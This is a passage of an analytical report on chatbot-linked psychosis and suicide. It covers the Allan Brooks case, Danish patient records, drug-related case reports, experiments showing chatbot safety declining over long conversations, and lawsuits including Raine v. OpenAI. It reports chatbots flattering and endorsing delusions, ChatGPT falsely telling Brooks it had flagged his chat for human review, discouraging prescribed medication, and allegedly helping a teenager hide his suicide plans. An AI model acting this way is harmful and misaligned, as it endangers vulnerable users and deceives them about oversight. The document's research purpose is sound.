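Brooks reportedly spent 300 hours on these conversations in 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. Reading a million words at 240 words a minute takes about 70 hours, and typing 90,000 at 40 words a minute takes about 38. The 300 hours probably include time spent thinking, waiting or doing other things with the chat open. The 108 hours of reading and typing alone would average about five hours a day, eleven times the highest daily average in the OpenAI–MIT trial.

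### How repeated reassurance can build a belief

Brooks had not finished high school and doubted the theory from the start. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. The repeated reassurance may have influenced him more than any single answer did.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* describes simulations in which a user who weighs evidence perfectly rationally becomes increasingly convinced of a false belief while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. This can happen even if the chatbot states only facts, because it can choose the ones that support the user's idea.

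A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the length of use could matter. Someone gives their theory a 1% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99. They assume that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a true theory as a false one, so each endorsement doubles the odds. After seven endorsements, the odds are 128 to 99, a 56% chance. After ten, the chance is 91%. If the chatbot would endorse any theory, its endorsements are not evidence, and the person's estimate should stay at 1% however many times they ask.

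This example explains how heavy use could strengthen a belief, but not why most people who are flattered never become delusional. Dohnány and colleagues propose that the user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, which then reinforce those beliefs, especially in vulnerable people who become more isolated as the conversation goes on.

### What Steven Adler found in the transcript

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the whole transcript of Brooks's exchanges with ChatGPT. He tested one conversation with classifiers that OpenAI had developed to detect behaviour that might reinforce delusions. According to the complaint, the classifiers flagged more than 80% of ChatGPT's roughly 200 messages in that conversation for over-validating Brooks, more than 85% for unwavering agreement and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

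OpenAI therefore had tools that could detect the pattern. The figures are harder to interpret as a measure of danger, because they come from a single conversation and Adler notes that the rate varied between conversations. We can't tell how unusual 85% is without the same figures for people who discuss mathematics with ChatGPT and stay well.

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) also reports that after the collapse, Brooks asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI and got a reply that it had marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. When Brooks wrote to the company, its support staff first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. In a later reply, OpenAI acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

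### How the episode ended

After experts failed to answer him, Brooks described the discoveries to Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini received the whole story in one message instead of helping to build it over thousands. When the journalists had Gemini continue excerpts from the existing conversation, it endorsed the breakthrough much as ChatGPT had. The fresh start may therefore have mattered more than the change of chatbot. Tests with scripted users can examine this possibility more systematically.

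Long use alone did not harm Brooks. He had used ChatGPT for about two years, for recipes, advice and complaints about his divorce, without any known delusion. His lawyers argue that ChatGPT had changed, because OpenAI had made it more flattering and given it a memory of earlier chats. But what he talked about and how many hours a day he spent also changed, and his state of mind may have changed before either. His case alone is not enough to tell which of these changes led to the delusion.

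### Brooks's earlier mental health

Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to both the newspaper and his lawyers, though that does not rule out an undiagnosed vulnerability. He had been through a contentious divorce, during which he had to dissolve his recruiting business. He also used cannabis regularly and used more as the conversations became stressful.

Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She considered Brooks's cannabis use significant because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks disagreed, saying he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. A therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan did not examine him, and the therapist met him only after the belief had collapsed.

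### Thirty-eight patients in Danish records

Psychiatric records include people who never volunteered for a study of chatbots. Sidse Godske Olsen and two colleagues examined the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in one region of Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently, settled their disagreements, and judged that chatbot use might have contributed to symptoms in 38 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* summarises the results.

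| Possible harm | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression, anxiety, ADHD symptoms, stress and other symptoms | 16 in total, fewer than 5 of each |

Some of these harms can occur without a long conversation, since asking a chatbot to count calories or describe suicide methods can take only a minute. The researchers also did not report how much the patients used chatbots, so the study supports a link between harm and chatbot use in general more than a link between harm and heavy use.

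The 38 patients with possible harm are 0.07% of all the patients, or about one in 1,420. The 11 with delusions are one in 4,900. Bergson and colleagues found a rate of the same order of magnitude, one in 7,700, for worsened psychosis in their larger set of medical records. These rates don't measure the risk to patients who use chatbots, because the denominators include people who never used one. If a fifth of the Danish patients used one, the recorded rate of possible harm among users would be about one in 280.

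The true number of cases is probably higher. Only 0.23% of the patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, though far more had probably used one, and staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use. The search would also have missed notes that named only Replika or Claude. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, calls the known cases the tip of the iceberg, but he also thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise in notes that mention chatbots.

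Staff may also be more likely to write about a chatbot when something has gone wrong, so 38 out of 126 is a poor guide to how often chatbot use turns out badly. Even so, the notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as to understand symptoms or feel less lonely. Aarhus University reports that the study does not establish causation. A patient who was already becoming delusional could have made ChatGPT part of the delusion, as people have long done with radios and televisions.

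### Case reports that involve drugs and sleeplessness

Individual case reports contain more detail about what else was happening. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who arrived at a British emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. At the start of that week he had taken a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours in six nights and had held long, emotionally intense conversations with ChatGPT. He believed that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

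ChatGPT advised him to sleep enough and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness" and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice. Even if the chatbot did not cause the episode, it may have harmed him by delaying treatment.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The transcript they obtained begins after the drug use, which fits that view, although he may have had other conversations they did not see. He improved over two weeks in hospital, where he took olanzapine, slept again and followed a care plan that barred ChatGPT. Any of these could have helped, so his recovery does not establish the cause.

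Other cases have similar complications. The 13-year-old girl whom Aquilina describes, for example, was not sleeping at all. Steakin (2025) reports in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* that a Wisconsin man with no previous diagnosis alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT led to his spending more than 60 days in hospital for manic episodes and delusions. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, cite a review that gathered 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use. They caution that such a collection can't show how common the problem is or what caused it.

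### Sleep loss as a symptom, a confounder or a route to harm

Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy in which people need little sleep, think and talk fast, and often feel destined for something great. It could therefore produce much of what appears in these transcripts without any help from a chatbot, including messages at three in the morning, sessions that last most of the day and theories that will supposedly change the world. Because a chatbot, unlike a friend, never stops to sleep, the mania leaves a very long log. Vasan counted Brooks's long hours without enough food or sleep among his signs of mania, and if she is right, some of the 300 hours were a symptom of it.

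Sleep loss can also trigger mania, especially in people with bipolar disorder, so long sessions could do harm by keeping people awake. Someone who chats for 14 hours a day has only ten left for sleep, work, meals and children. Trials of short daily conversations could not test the effects of losing that much time. Morrin and colleagues suggest that compulsive use and disrupted sleep may precede a marked deterioration, so both could be warning signs.

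The possible explanations differ in the order of events and in what shorter sessions would achieve.

| Explanation | Expected order | Would shorter sessions prevent the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Mania causes the long sessions | Mood rises and sleep falls, then chats lengthen | Probably not, though the delusion might be milder |
| Drugs or a crisis cause both | Drug use or the crisis comes before the sleeplessness and the long chats | Probably not, with the same exception |
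| Long sessions cause sleep loss, which causes mania | Chats lengthen while mood is normal, then sleep falls and mood rises | Often, if the person sleeps instead |

More than one can apply to the same person. Someone might stay up late because a conversation is absorbing, become slightly manic from lack of sleep, and then stay up later still because of the mania.

Brooks's timeline fits the last row fairly well. The conversation began on an ordinary afternoon, ChatGPT was praising his insight within hours, and accounts describe him skipping meals and sleeping little only later. But the transcript does not show how he had slept in the week before 6 May, and talking about number theory for eight hours on the first day could itself have been an early sign of mania.

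Adjusting for sleep in a larger study would not resolve this, because it would hide any harm that long sessions do by cutting sleep. Researchers would learn more by checking whether sleep declined before or after the first delusional message. Eleven of the logs that Moore and colleagues collected include timestamps, and the longest gap between messages each night gives a rough upper limit on uninterrupted sleep, though a long gap would not prove that the person had slept. Data from a watch or phone would be better, particularly if they covered the weeks before the conversations grew long.

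## Whether chatbots respond less safely as a conversation grows

Long conversations could also be harmful if the chatbot's replies become less safe as the conversation grows. Researchers cannot determine this from real transcripts, because the user changes too. Three weeks into a delusional spiral, a person may be sleeping less and writing stranger messages, and this may affect the replies.

Researchers can avoid this problem by scripting the user's messages in advance. They send a chatbot the same message with no history and again after a long conversation, then compare the replies. Because the message is identical, neither the user's prior vulnerability nor reverse causation can explain a difference.

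Chance can still explain a difference in responses, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. The content of the history also matters, since a hundred messages about a delusion differ from no messages in subject as well as length. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to include an equally long conversation about something ordinary for comparison, which none of the experiments below did.

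### OpenAI's statement and later changes

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. OpenAI did not say how often this happened, after how many messages, or why the training would degrade.

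In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot after finding that longer sessions were more likely to stray from the intended tone, according to Morrin and colleagues.

In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to a different model for individual messages on sensitive topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). In October, OpenAI updated the default model, which it said was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

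That month, OpenAI also published a test using conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. Morrin and colleagues report that the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's latest updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

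OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these gains do not show how many unsafe replies remain. A rise from 40% to 60% safe replies is a 50% improvement, and so is a rise from 60% to 90%, but the first leaves four times as many unsafe replies. The May updates cover only self-harm and violence, not delusions.

### The same questions after 0, 50 and 116 turns

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 16 December 2025. One researcher had already held a conversation of 116 turns, or roughly 22,000 words, with an earlier version of GPT-5, playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation.

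The researchers gave each model none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by one of 12 test messages in which Lee raised subjects such as stopping his medication or cutting off his family. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. The table compares average scores with no history and with the full conversation.

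| Model | Risk score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | Rose from 0.77 to 2.12 | Fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rose from 0.90 to 2.08 | No significant change (average 0.64) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | No significant change (average 1.91) | No significant change (average 0.33) |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Fell from 0.33 to almost 0 | Rose from 1.71 to about 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No significant change (average 0.26) | Rose from 1.96 to 2.47 |

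The averages for the full conversation appear to include three extra messages that the researchers used only there. These messages cannot explain GPT-4o's rise in risk, because even if its replies to all three had scored the maximum of 3, its other 12 replies would still average 1.90.

With no conversation history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no consciousness, but after the full conversation it claimed to be an emergent mind. After 50 turns, Gemini 3 Pro still urged him to stay on his medication, but its reasons assumed that the simulation was real. Grok 4.1 Fast's replies were already the riskiest with no history, so they could not get much worse.

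Nicholls and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved because the conversation history gave them evidence that Lee was unwell. When Lee asked for ways to test the simulation, GPT-5.2 offered some if it had no history, but after 50 turns it refused and warned him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. Testing only single messages would have made GPT-4o look safer than it was in a long conversation, and GPT-5.2 look less safe.

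Claude's safety score peaked at 2.79 after 50 turns and was lower after 116, when a few replies treated parts of the delusion as real while urging caution. The drop might be due to the extra messages, or it might be the start of a decline. The test was too short to tell. In the delusional chat logs that researchers have studied, most users had at least one conversation of more than 500 messages.

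Nicholls and colleagues caution that length alone cannot explain their results, because Lee's beliefs also became more extreme as the conversation went on. They collected only one reply to nearly every message, and all the messages came from one fictional user.

### Real conversations replayed to GPT-5.4

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on messages that 18 people had written during delusional spirals. They gave the models excerpts of up to 20 messages from these conversations, and another model, GPT-5.1, checked each reply for 16 behaviours. For GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, they also included as many as 400 earlier messages from the same conversation.

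When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them. The first figure covers all the self-harm excerpts, but the second covers only those with at least 350 messages before them. If half the excerpts led to failure 41% of the time at any length and the other half 19% of the time, the overall rate would be 30%, and dropping the second half would raise it to 41% even though length had no effect. The self-harm excerpts also came from only six people.

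The researchers then estimated the effect of length while allowing for how the chatbot had behaved earlier in the conversation:

chance of the behaviour = α + β₁ × (extra messages ÷ 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier chatbot replies with that behaviour ÷ 0.1) + error

With each 100 extra messages, delusional replies became about 4 percentage points more common, and replies that expressed a personal bond about 6 points more common. Replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points less common. Flattery and active help with harm showed no clear change.

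The "delusional" category includes using mystical language as well as endorsing delusions. In the 20-message excerpts chosen to test each behaviour, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of replies but used mystical themes in 41.1%. Much of the increase could therefore be in mystical language rather than agreement with false beliefs.

GPT-5.4 was one of the safest models in these short excerpts. Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions in 12.3% of replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.1% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%. Moore and colleagues did not test how these models' replies changed with conversation length.

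GPT-5.4's decline and GPT-5.2's improvement may be compatible, because the two experiments cover different stretches of a conversation. Nicholls and colleagues started with no history, so the model learned a great deal about Lee in the first 50 turns. In *DelusionEval*, the model usually had up to 20 messages of context before the researchers added more. Early messages may help a chatbot to detect a crisis, and hundreds more may then weaken its response. No experiment has followed one model through both stages, and differences between the models or the scoring could also explain the results.

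### Thirty messages that slowly get worse

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested whether chatbots notice a user's gradual decline. In November and December 2025, they sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The user first mentions stress and asks about online privacy, then becomes increasingly convinced that someone is manipulating him through technology. Four psychology students rated each reply on a scale from naive engagement to a stable clinical view of what was happening.

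| First day the replies raised a possible mental health problem | Models | Days with advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 23 to 28 |
| 7 to 14 | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | 0 |
| 21 to 26 | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 to 9 |
| Never | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 0 |

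The messages grew more alarming as the conversation grew longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of content. It does show that some models kept answering a user whose condition was slowly worsening as if nothing were wrong. The four models in the last row offered more emotional support over the month without mentioning possible illness. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help only on day 3.

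An earlier warning is not always better. Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user's experience as a clinical problem too soon, since by day 3 the user had only lost some sleep and worried about being watched.

The subject of the conversation may matter as much as its length. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared simulated users whose distress grew in the same way, some with delusions and some without. When the user was only distressed, the models stepped in more often as the conversation went on. When the user was also delusional, two smaller models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, almost never stepped in, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stepped in early and kept doing so.

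### Why earlier messages might change later replies

A language model generates each reply from the text in its context window, including its own earlier replies. The size of this window limits how much text the model can process at once. The original ChatGPT could process only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the start of a conversation. Some newer models can process more than 700,000. Nicholls and colleagues argue that chatbots could not have sustained shared delusions in their present form without this increase.

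*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a model to classify 150 ordinary conversations and found that chatbots relied too heavily on their own past replies in roughly 14% of turns. In one case, a chatbot carried an invented fact about a novel from one reply into the next.

Agreement could accumulate in the same way. If a chatbot has agreed 20 times that the user is under surveillance, agreeing again fits the conversation better than objecting. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, propose a wider loop where agreeable replies also keep vulnerable people talking. They cite an experiment in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the affirming replies. Nobody has shown that this loop makes chatbots respond less safely in long conversations.

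*DelusionEval* found that longer histories were still associated with worse replies after controlling for the share of similar earlier replies, which suggests that accumulated agreement is not the whole explanation. But the analysis did not adjust for the user's messages, which may also have become more extreme.

It is also unclear why the same history made some models safer and others riskier. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that training a model in general values prepares it for unfamiliar situations better than training it on specific dangers, but they did not test this. The decline does seem avoidable. In the simulated conversations of *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language increased over time, but less when the model received a score of the user's current state.

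### Memory and new conversations

These experiments measure length by the number of earlier messages in one conversation, which is not the same as heavy use. A person who sends five messages and gets five replies each day in the same conversation will reach 350 messages in about five weeks without a long sitting. Someone who talks for three hours a day but keeps starting new conversations may never reach that many messages in any of them.

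A reminder to take a break therefore won't remove the influence of earlier messages if the person returns to the same conversation. Starting a new conversation removes that influence, unless the chatbot has stored memories of the old one. Several chatbots now keep personal details between conversations, which could carry a delusional theme into each new chat.

None of these experiments tested that possibility, but Moore and colleagues found one hint that memory may matter. When they gave the excerpts to GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from the same model. The original chatbot may have had memories or instructions that the test left out. But the researchers had chosen the excerpts because the original replies were bad, so new replies would probably have looked better anyway.

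Memory can also protect people. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry a user's earlier mention of suicide into new chats.

### From a worse reply to harm

No distressed person read the replies in these experiments, so the results cannot show that anyone would have been harmed. A scripted user also sends the next message regardless of what the chatbot writes. A real user might argue, close the app, or switch to a chatbot that agrees more readily after getting a cautious reply.

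Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. They recommend asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue. They also recommend tracking people's sleep and behaviour afterwards. They warn that ending a conversation abruptly may do harm, so a refusal that scores well in a test might not be the best response for the person.

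Even if 350 extra messages do make GPT-5.4 fail to discourage self-harm 11 percentage points more often, the number of people this harms depends on how many suicidal users have conversations that long and how often a discouraging reply would have changed what they did, neither of which the experiments measure.

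## Lawsuits over suicides after months of chatbot conversation

In lawsuits against chatbot companies, families allege that people in distress received dangerous replies and later died by suicide. *Raine v. OpenAI* has the fullest public account from both sides. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. No court has tested their claims, or those in the other cases below, at trial.

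### Adam Raine's seven months with ChatGPT

The family's lawyers set out the history in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which quotes many of Adam's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

| Date | What the family alleges |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Adam begins using ChatGPT regularly, mainly for schoolwork. |
| Late autumn 2024 | He writes about loneliness and anxiety, and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. |
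| December 2024 | He writes that knowing suicide is possible calms him. OpenAI's software flags two or three messages a week for self-harm. |
| January 2025 | He has a few dozen chats a day. ChatGPT begins discussing suicide methods with him. |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI removes suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. |
| March 2025 | He averages 3.7 hours a day, often past 2 a.m. On 22 March he reports the first of four suicide attempts in two weeks. |
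| April 2025 | He has more than 300 chats a day, and the software flags more than 20 messages a week. |
| 11 April 2025 | He dies by suicide. |

In March, Adam was using ChatGPT about eight times as much as the heaviest user in the OpenAI–MIT trial. His lawyers also give a peak of more than 650 messages a day. That agrees with the figure of 300 chats if "chats" counts only Adam's messages and the 650 includes ChatGPT's replies.

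OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages and images for signs of self-harm, flagged 377 messages, scoring 181 above 50% and 23 above 90%. The lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. A reply naming a suicide hotline would presumably count as a mention, so the 1,275 figure does not show how often ChatGPT encouraged him.

Flagged messages became roughly eight to ten times as frequent between December and April, mainly because he was writing more. His daily messages rose by a similar factor between January and April. If the flagged messages were all his own, they made up around 1% of what he wrote both early and late.

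These counts don't show how much more serious the messages became. In December he described suicide as a comforting thought, and by late March he was reporting attempts. The software also missed some of the most serious material, including the last photograph he sent, hours before his death. It scored the photograph at 0%, but his lawyers consider it plain evidence of what he intended.

The most serious allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote. The family alleges that it gave Adam practical information about methods, advised him on hiding an injury from an earlier attempt, and offered to help him write a note. When Adam suggested leaving a sign of his plans in his room so that somebody would intervene, ChatGPT asked him not to. After he had a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about his pain for now.

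Edelson PC blames the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The model stored personal details by default, flattered users and wrote as if it had feelings. In May 2024, OpenAI also replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers add that GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's single-message tests of requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on tests with several turns. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole drop.

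### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

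Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that, according to OpenAI, Adam said his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11. OpenAI also claims that he had increased his dose of a medication, which he said worsened his depression and made him suicidal, and that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and felt ignored. The company argues that he misused ChatGPT because its terms forbid users from seeking advice about suicide.

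Both sides agree that Adam was vulnerable long before he used ChatGPT. The family's complaint quotes a message from the day before he died in which he wrote that he had been "suicidal since I was like 11", though he may have misremembered or exaggerated.

The medication's role is harder to assess because the public reports do not give the date Adam increased his dose. An increase in January or February could have contributed to both his worsening state and his heavier use, making it a confounder. An increase in April could not explain why he was already spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT in March.

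The figure of 100 referrals is compatible with the family's account. Edelson PC describes exchanges in which ChatGPT offered crisis resources, then answered the original question after another message or two. The count also excludes alarming messages that received no referral. If each referral was a reply to a different flagged message, 277 of the 377 flagged messages received none.

OpenAI's argument about its terms of use concerns who was responsible, not how the conversations affected Adam. He could have broken the terms and still been harmed by the replies. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the company's response "disturbing" and said that it "tries to find fault in everyone else". He objected in particular to the claim that Adam had broken the rules, saying that ChatGPT had responded to him as OpenAI had programmed it to.

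Adam's parents allege that OpenAI knew GPT-4o's emotional features would endanger minors and other vulnerable users, and released it anyway. Their case does not depend on Adam having been well, because on this view his earlier suicidal thoughts are a reason the company should have protected him.

### Why the same rise in use fits both accounts

Adam's family says that ChatGPT's replies drew him into longer conversations, that he confided less in other people, and that his condition worsened. OpenAI says that an old illness worsened for other reasons, and that he wrote to ChatGPT more because he was in distress. In either case, he would have sent more messages, stayed up later and talked more about suicide, so his increased use cannot show which account is right.

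The order of events gives a little evidence about cause. Adam wrote about suicide in December, before his use rose steeply, and said the thoughts went back years, so heavy use of ChatGPT cannot have started them. The attempts listed in the complaint took place between 22 March and 4 April, when he was already a very heavy user.

Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, so the open question is whether the conversations helped turn long-standing thoughts into attempts. The timeline is consistent with this but does not establish it. On 10 March, Adam told ChatGPT that he had already come close many times. The complaint does not date those occasions, and some may have come before his use became heavy.

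Adam's lawyers link the rise in his use to OpenAI's rule change of 12 February. A before-and-after comparison of one person is weak evidence, because a new dose of medication or a falling-out in the same month could explain the rise equally well. But the rule change applied to everyone, so OpenAI's records could test the lawyers' explanation. If the rule change made suicidal users talk for longer, many of them should have started doing so after 12 February, whereas a change in Adam's own life would have affected only him.

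Both accounts could also be partly true. Adam might have turned to ChatGPT because he was getting worse, and some of its replies might then have made him worse. An earlier vulnerability would not rule out the chatbot as a cause.

The case is stronger evidence about particular replies than about hours of use. Someone who had used ChatGPT for ten minutes could in principle have received the same practical information or the same advice to keep something from a parent. Heavy use still creates more chances to receive such replies. If a chatbot gave a dangerous reply once in 1,000, someone who received 300 replies a day would get about two dangerous ones a week, even if replies did not become less safe as conversations grew longer.

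### Three other deaths with different patterns of use

Sewell Setzer III, Zane Shamblin and Mathias Habib also died by suicide after using chatbots, but their patterns of use differed from Adam's and from each other's.

| Person and age | Use before death | Known vulnerability | Main allegation | Company's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | About ten months on Character.AI | Anxiety and a mood disorder, diagnosed after he began using the app | The company released an unsafe product to teenagers | Free speech protects the chatbot's output |
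| Zane Shamblin, 23 | A final ChatGPT session of more than four hours | He was already preparing for suicide during the session | ChatGPT encouraged him to go ahead | OpenAI said it was reviewing the new lawsuits |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | Nearly three years of light ChatGPT use, then three months of intense conversation | None, according to his family | ChatGPT led him towards seeing suicide as acceptable | No response in the reports of the lawsuit |

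Setzer used the companion app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google for wrongful death and negligence, among other claims, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). According to her complaint, he used the app from April 2023 until his death in February 2024. Thubron describes the claim that he became obsessed with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

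A therapist made his diagnoses after he had started using the app, so the anxiety could have drawn him to it, developed because of it, or had nothing to do with it. His case also doesn't show whether any harm came from how much he used the app or from what he used it for. Adam Raine began with homework and later treated ChatGPT as a confidant, whereas Character.AI offers conversation with a character from the first message.

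The court never decided whether the app caused Setzer's death. In May 2025, the judge allowed Garcia's claims about defective design and inadequate warnings to proceed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the two sides then settled before a ruling on the merits. A settlement does not establish fault, and it can prevent evidence from coming out at trial.

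Shamblin's parents sued OpenAI in November 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) summarises Oregon's account of his final conversation. He told ChatGPT about his preparations, including a note. ChatGPT allegedly replied that what he felt was clarity and ended with an affectionate farewell.

Shamblin's four-hour session just before his death is weaker evidence that long sessions are dangerous than it appears, because his intention to die may have produced the long session. He described preparations he had already made, and someone who has decided to die but is hesitating could spend hours talking to anything that responds.

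Because he was still hesitating, ChatGPT's replies could have mattered. Over four hours, it had many opportunities to urge him to call someone, and he might have listened. The conversation could have contributed to his death even if it was not the reason he first considered suicide. His final night is weak evidence of how the earlier months of use affected him. A full transcript and his medical history would be more informative.

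At first, prior vulnerability does not seem to explain Habib's case. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for homework and for questions about cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult.

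His parents allege that over three months ChatGPT moved the conversation from Stoicism to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later. The family says he had no history of mental health problems. They also say police found no illness or family conflict and named the long philosophical conversations as a contributing factor.

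He used the chatbot lightly for nearly three years without any known harm, so length of use alone does not explain what happened to him. As in Allan Brooks's case, the amount of use and the subject of conversation changed together, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

The absence of known illness is limited evidence that a person was well. Adam Raine told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his suicide attempts, and his parents learned of ChatGPT's role only when they searched his devices after he died. Habib could also have hidden his distress. An interest in whether life has meaning is common at 15, but it can also be an early sign of depression.

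Who introduced the darker ideas also matters. IT-Online repeats the lawyers' claim that ChatGPT led Habib into these philosophical conversations "unprompted", while LBCI's account begins with his question about Stoicism. Both could be true if he asked about Marcus Aurelius and ChatGPT was the first to bring up nihilism, which could be checked in the transcript.

Habib's conversations also came after OpenAI updated its default model in October 2025 to handle long and distressing conversations better. If the allegations are accurate and he was using the default model, those changes did not prevent the failure.

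### What court filings can establish

Lawyers choose which families to represent and which messages to quote. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, warns that the plaintiffs' summary of their cases is partisan. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the chats quoted in the Raine lawsuit are selective and need context.

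OpenAI's account is also selective. The company counts referrals to crisis services, but public reports of its answer to the lawsuit include no count of replies that broke its own rules. It submitted the full transcripts under seal. In December 2025, it said that the Raine family wanted only part of them to stay sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

Even selected messages can be strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote and when. Missing context may change the meaning of an authentic reply, but the chatbot still wrote it. One authentic example is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. Dated messages can also rule out some explanations, as Adam's message in December rules out the idea that hours of daily use started his suicidal thoughts.

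Filings cannot show how often such failures lead to a death. In a memorandum published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,500 of those users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

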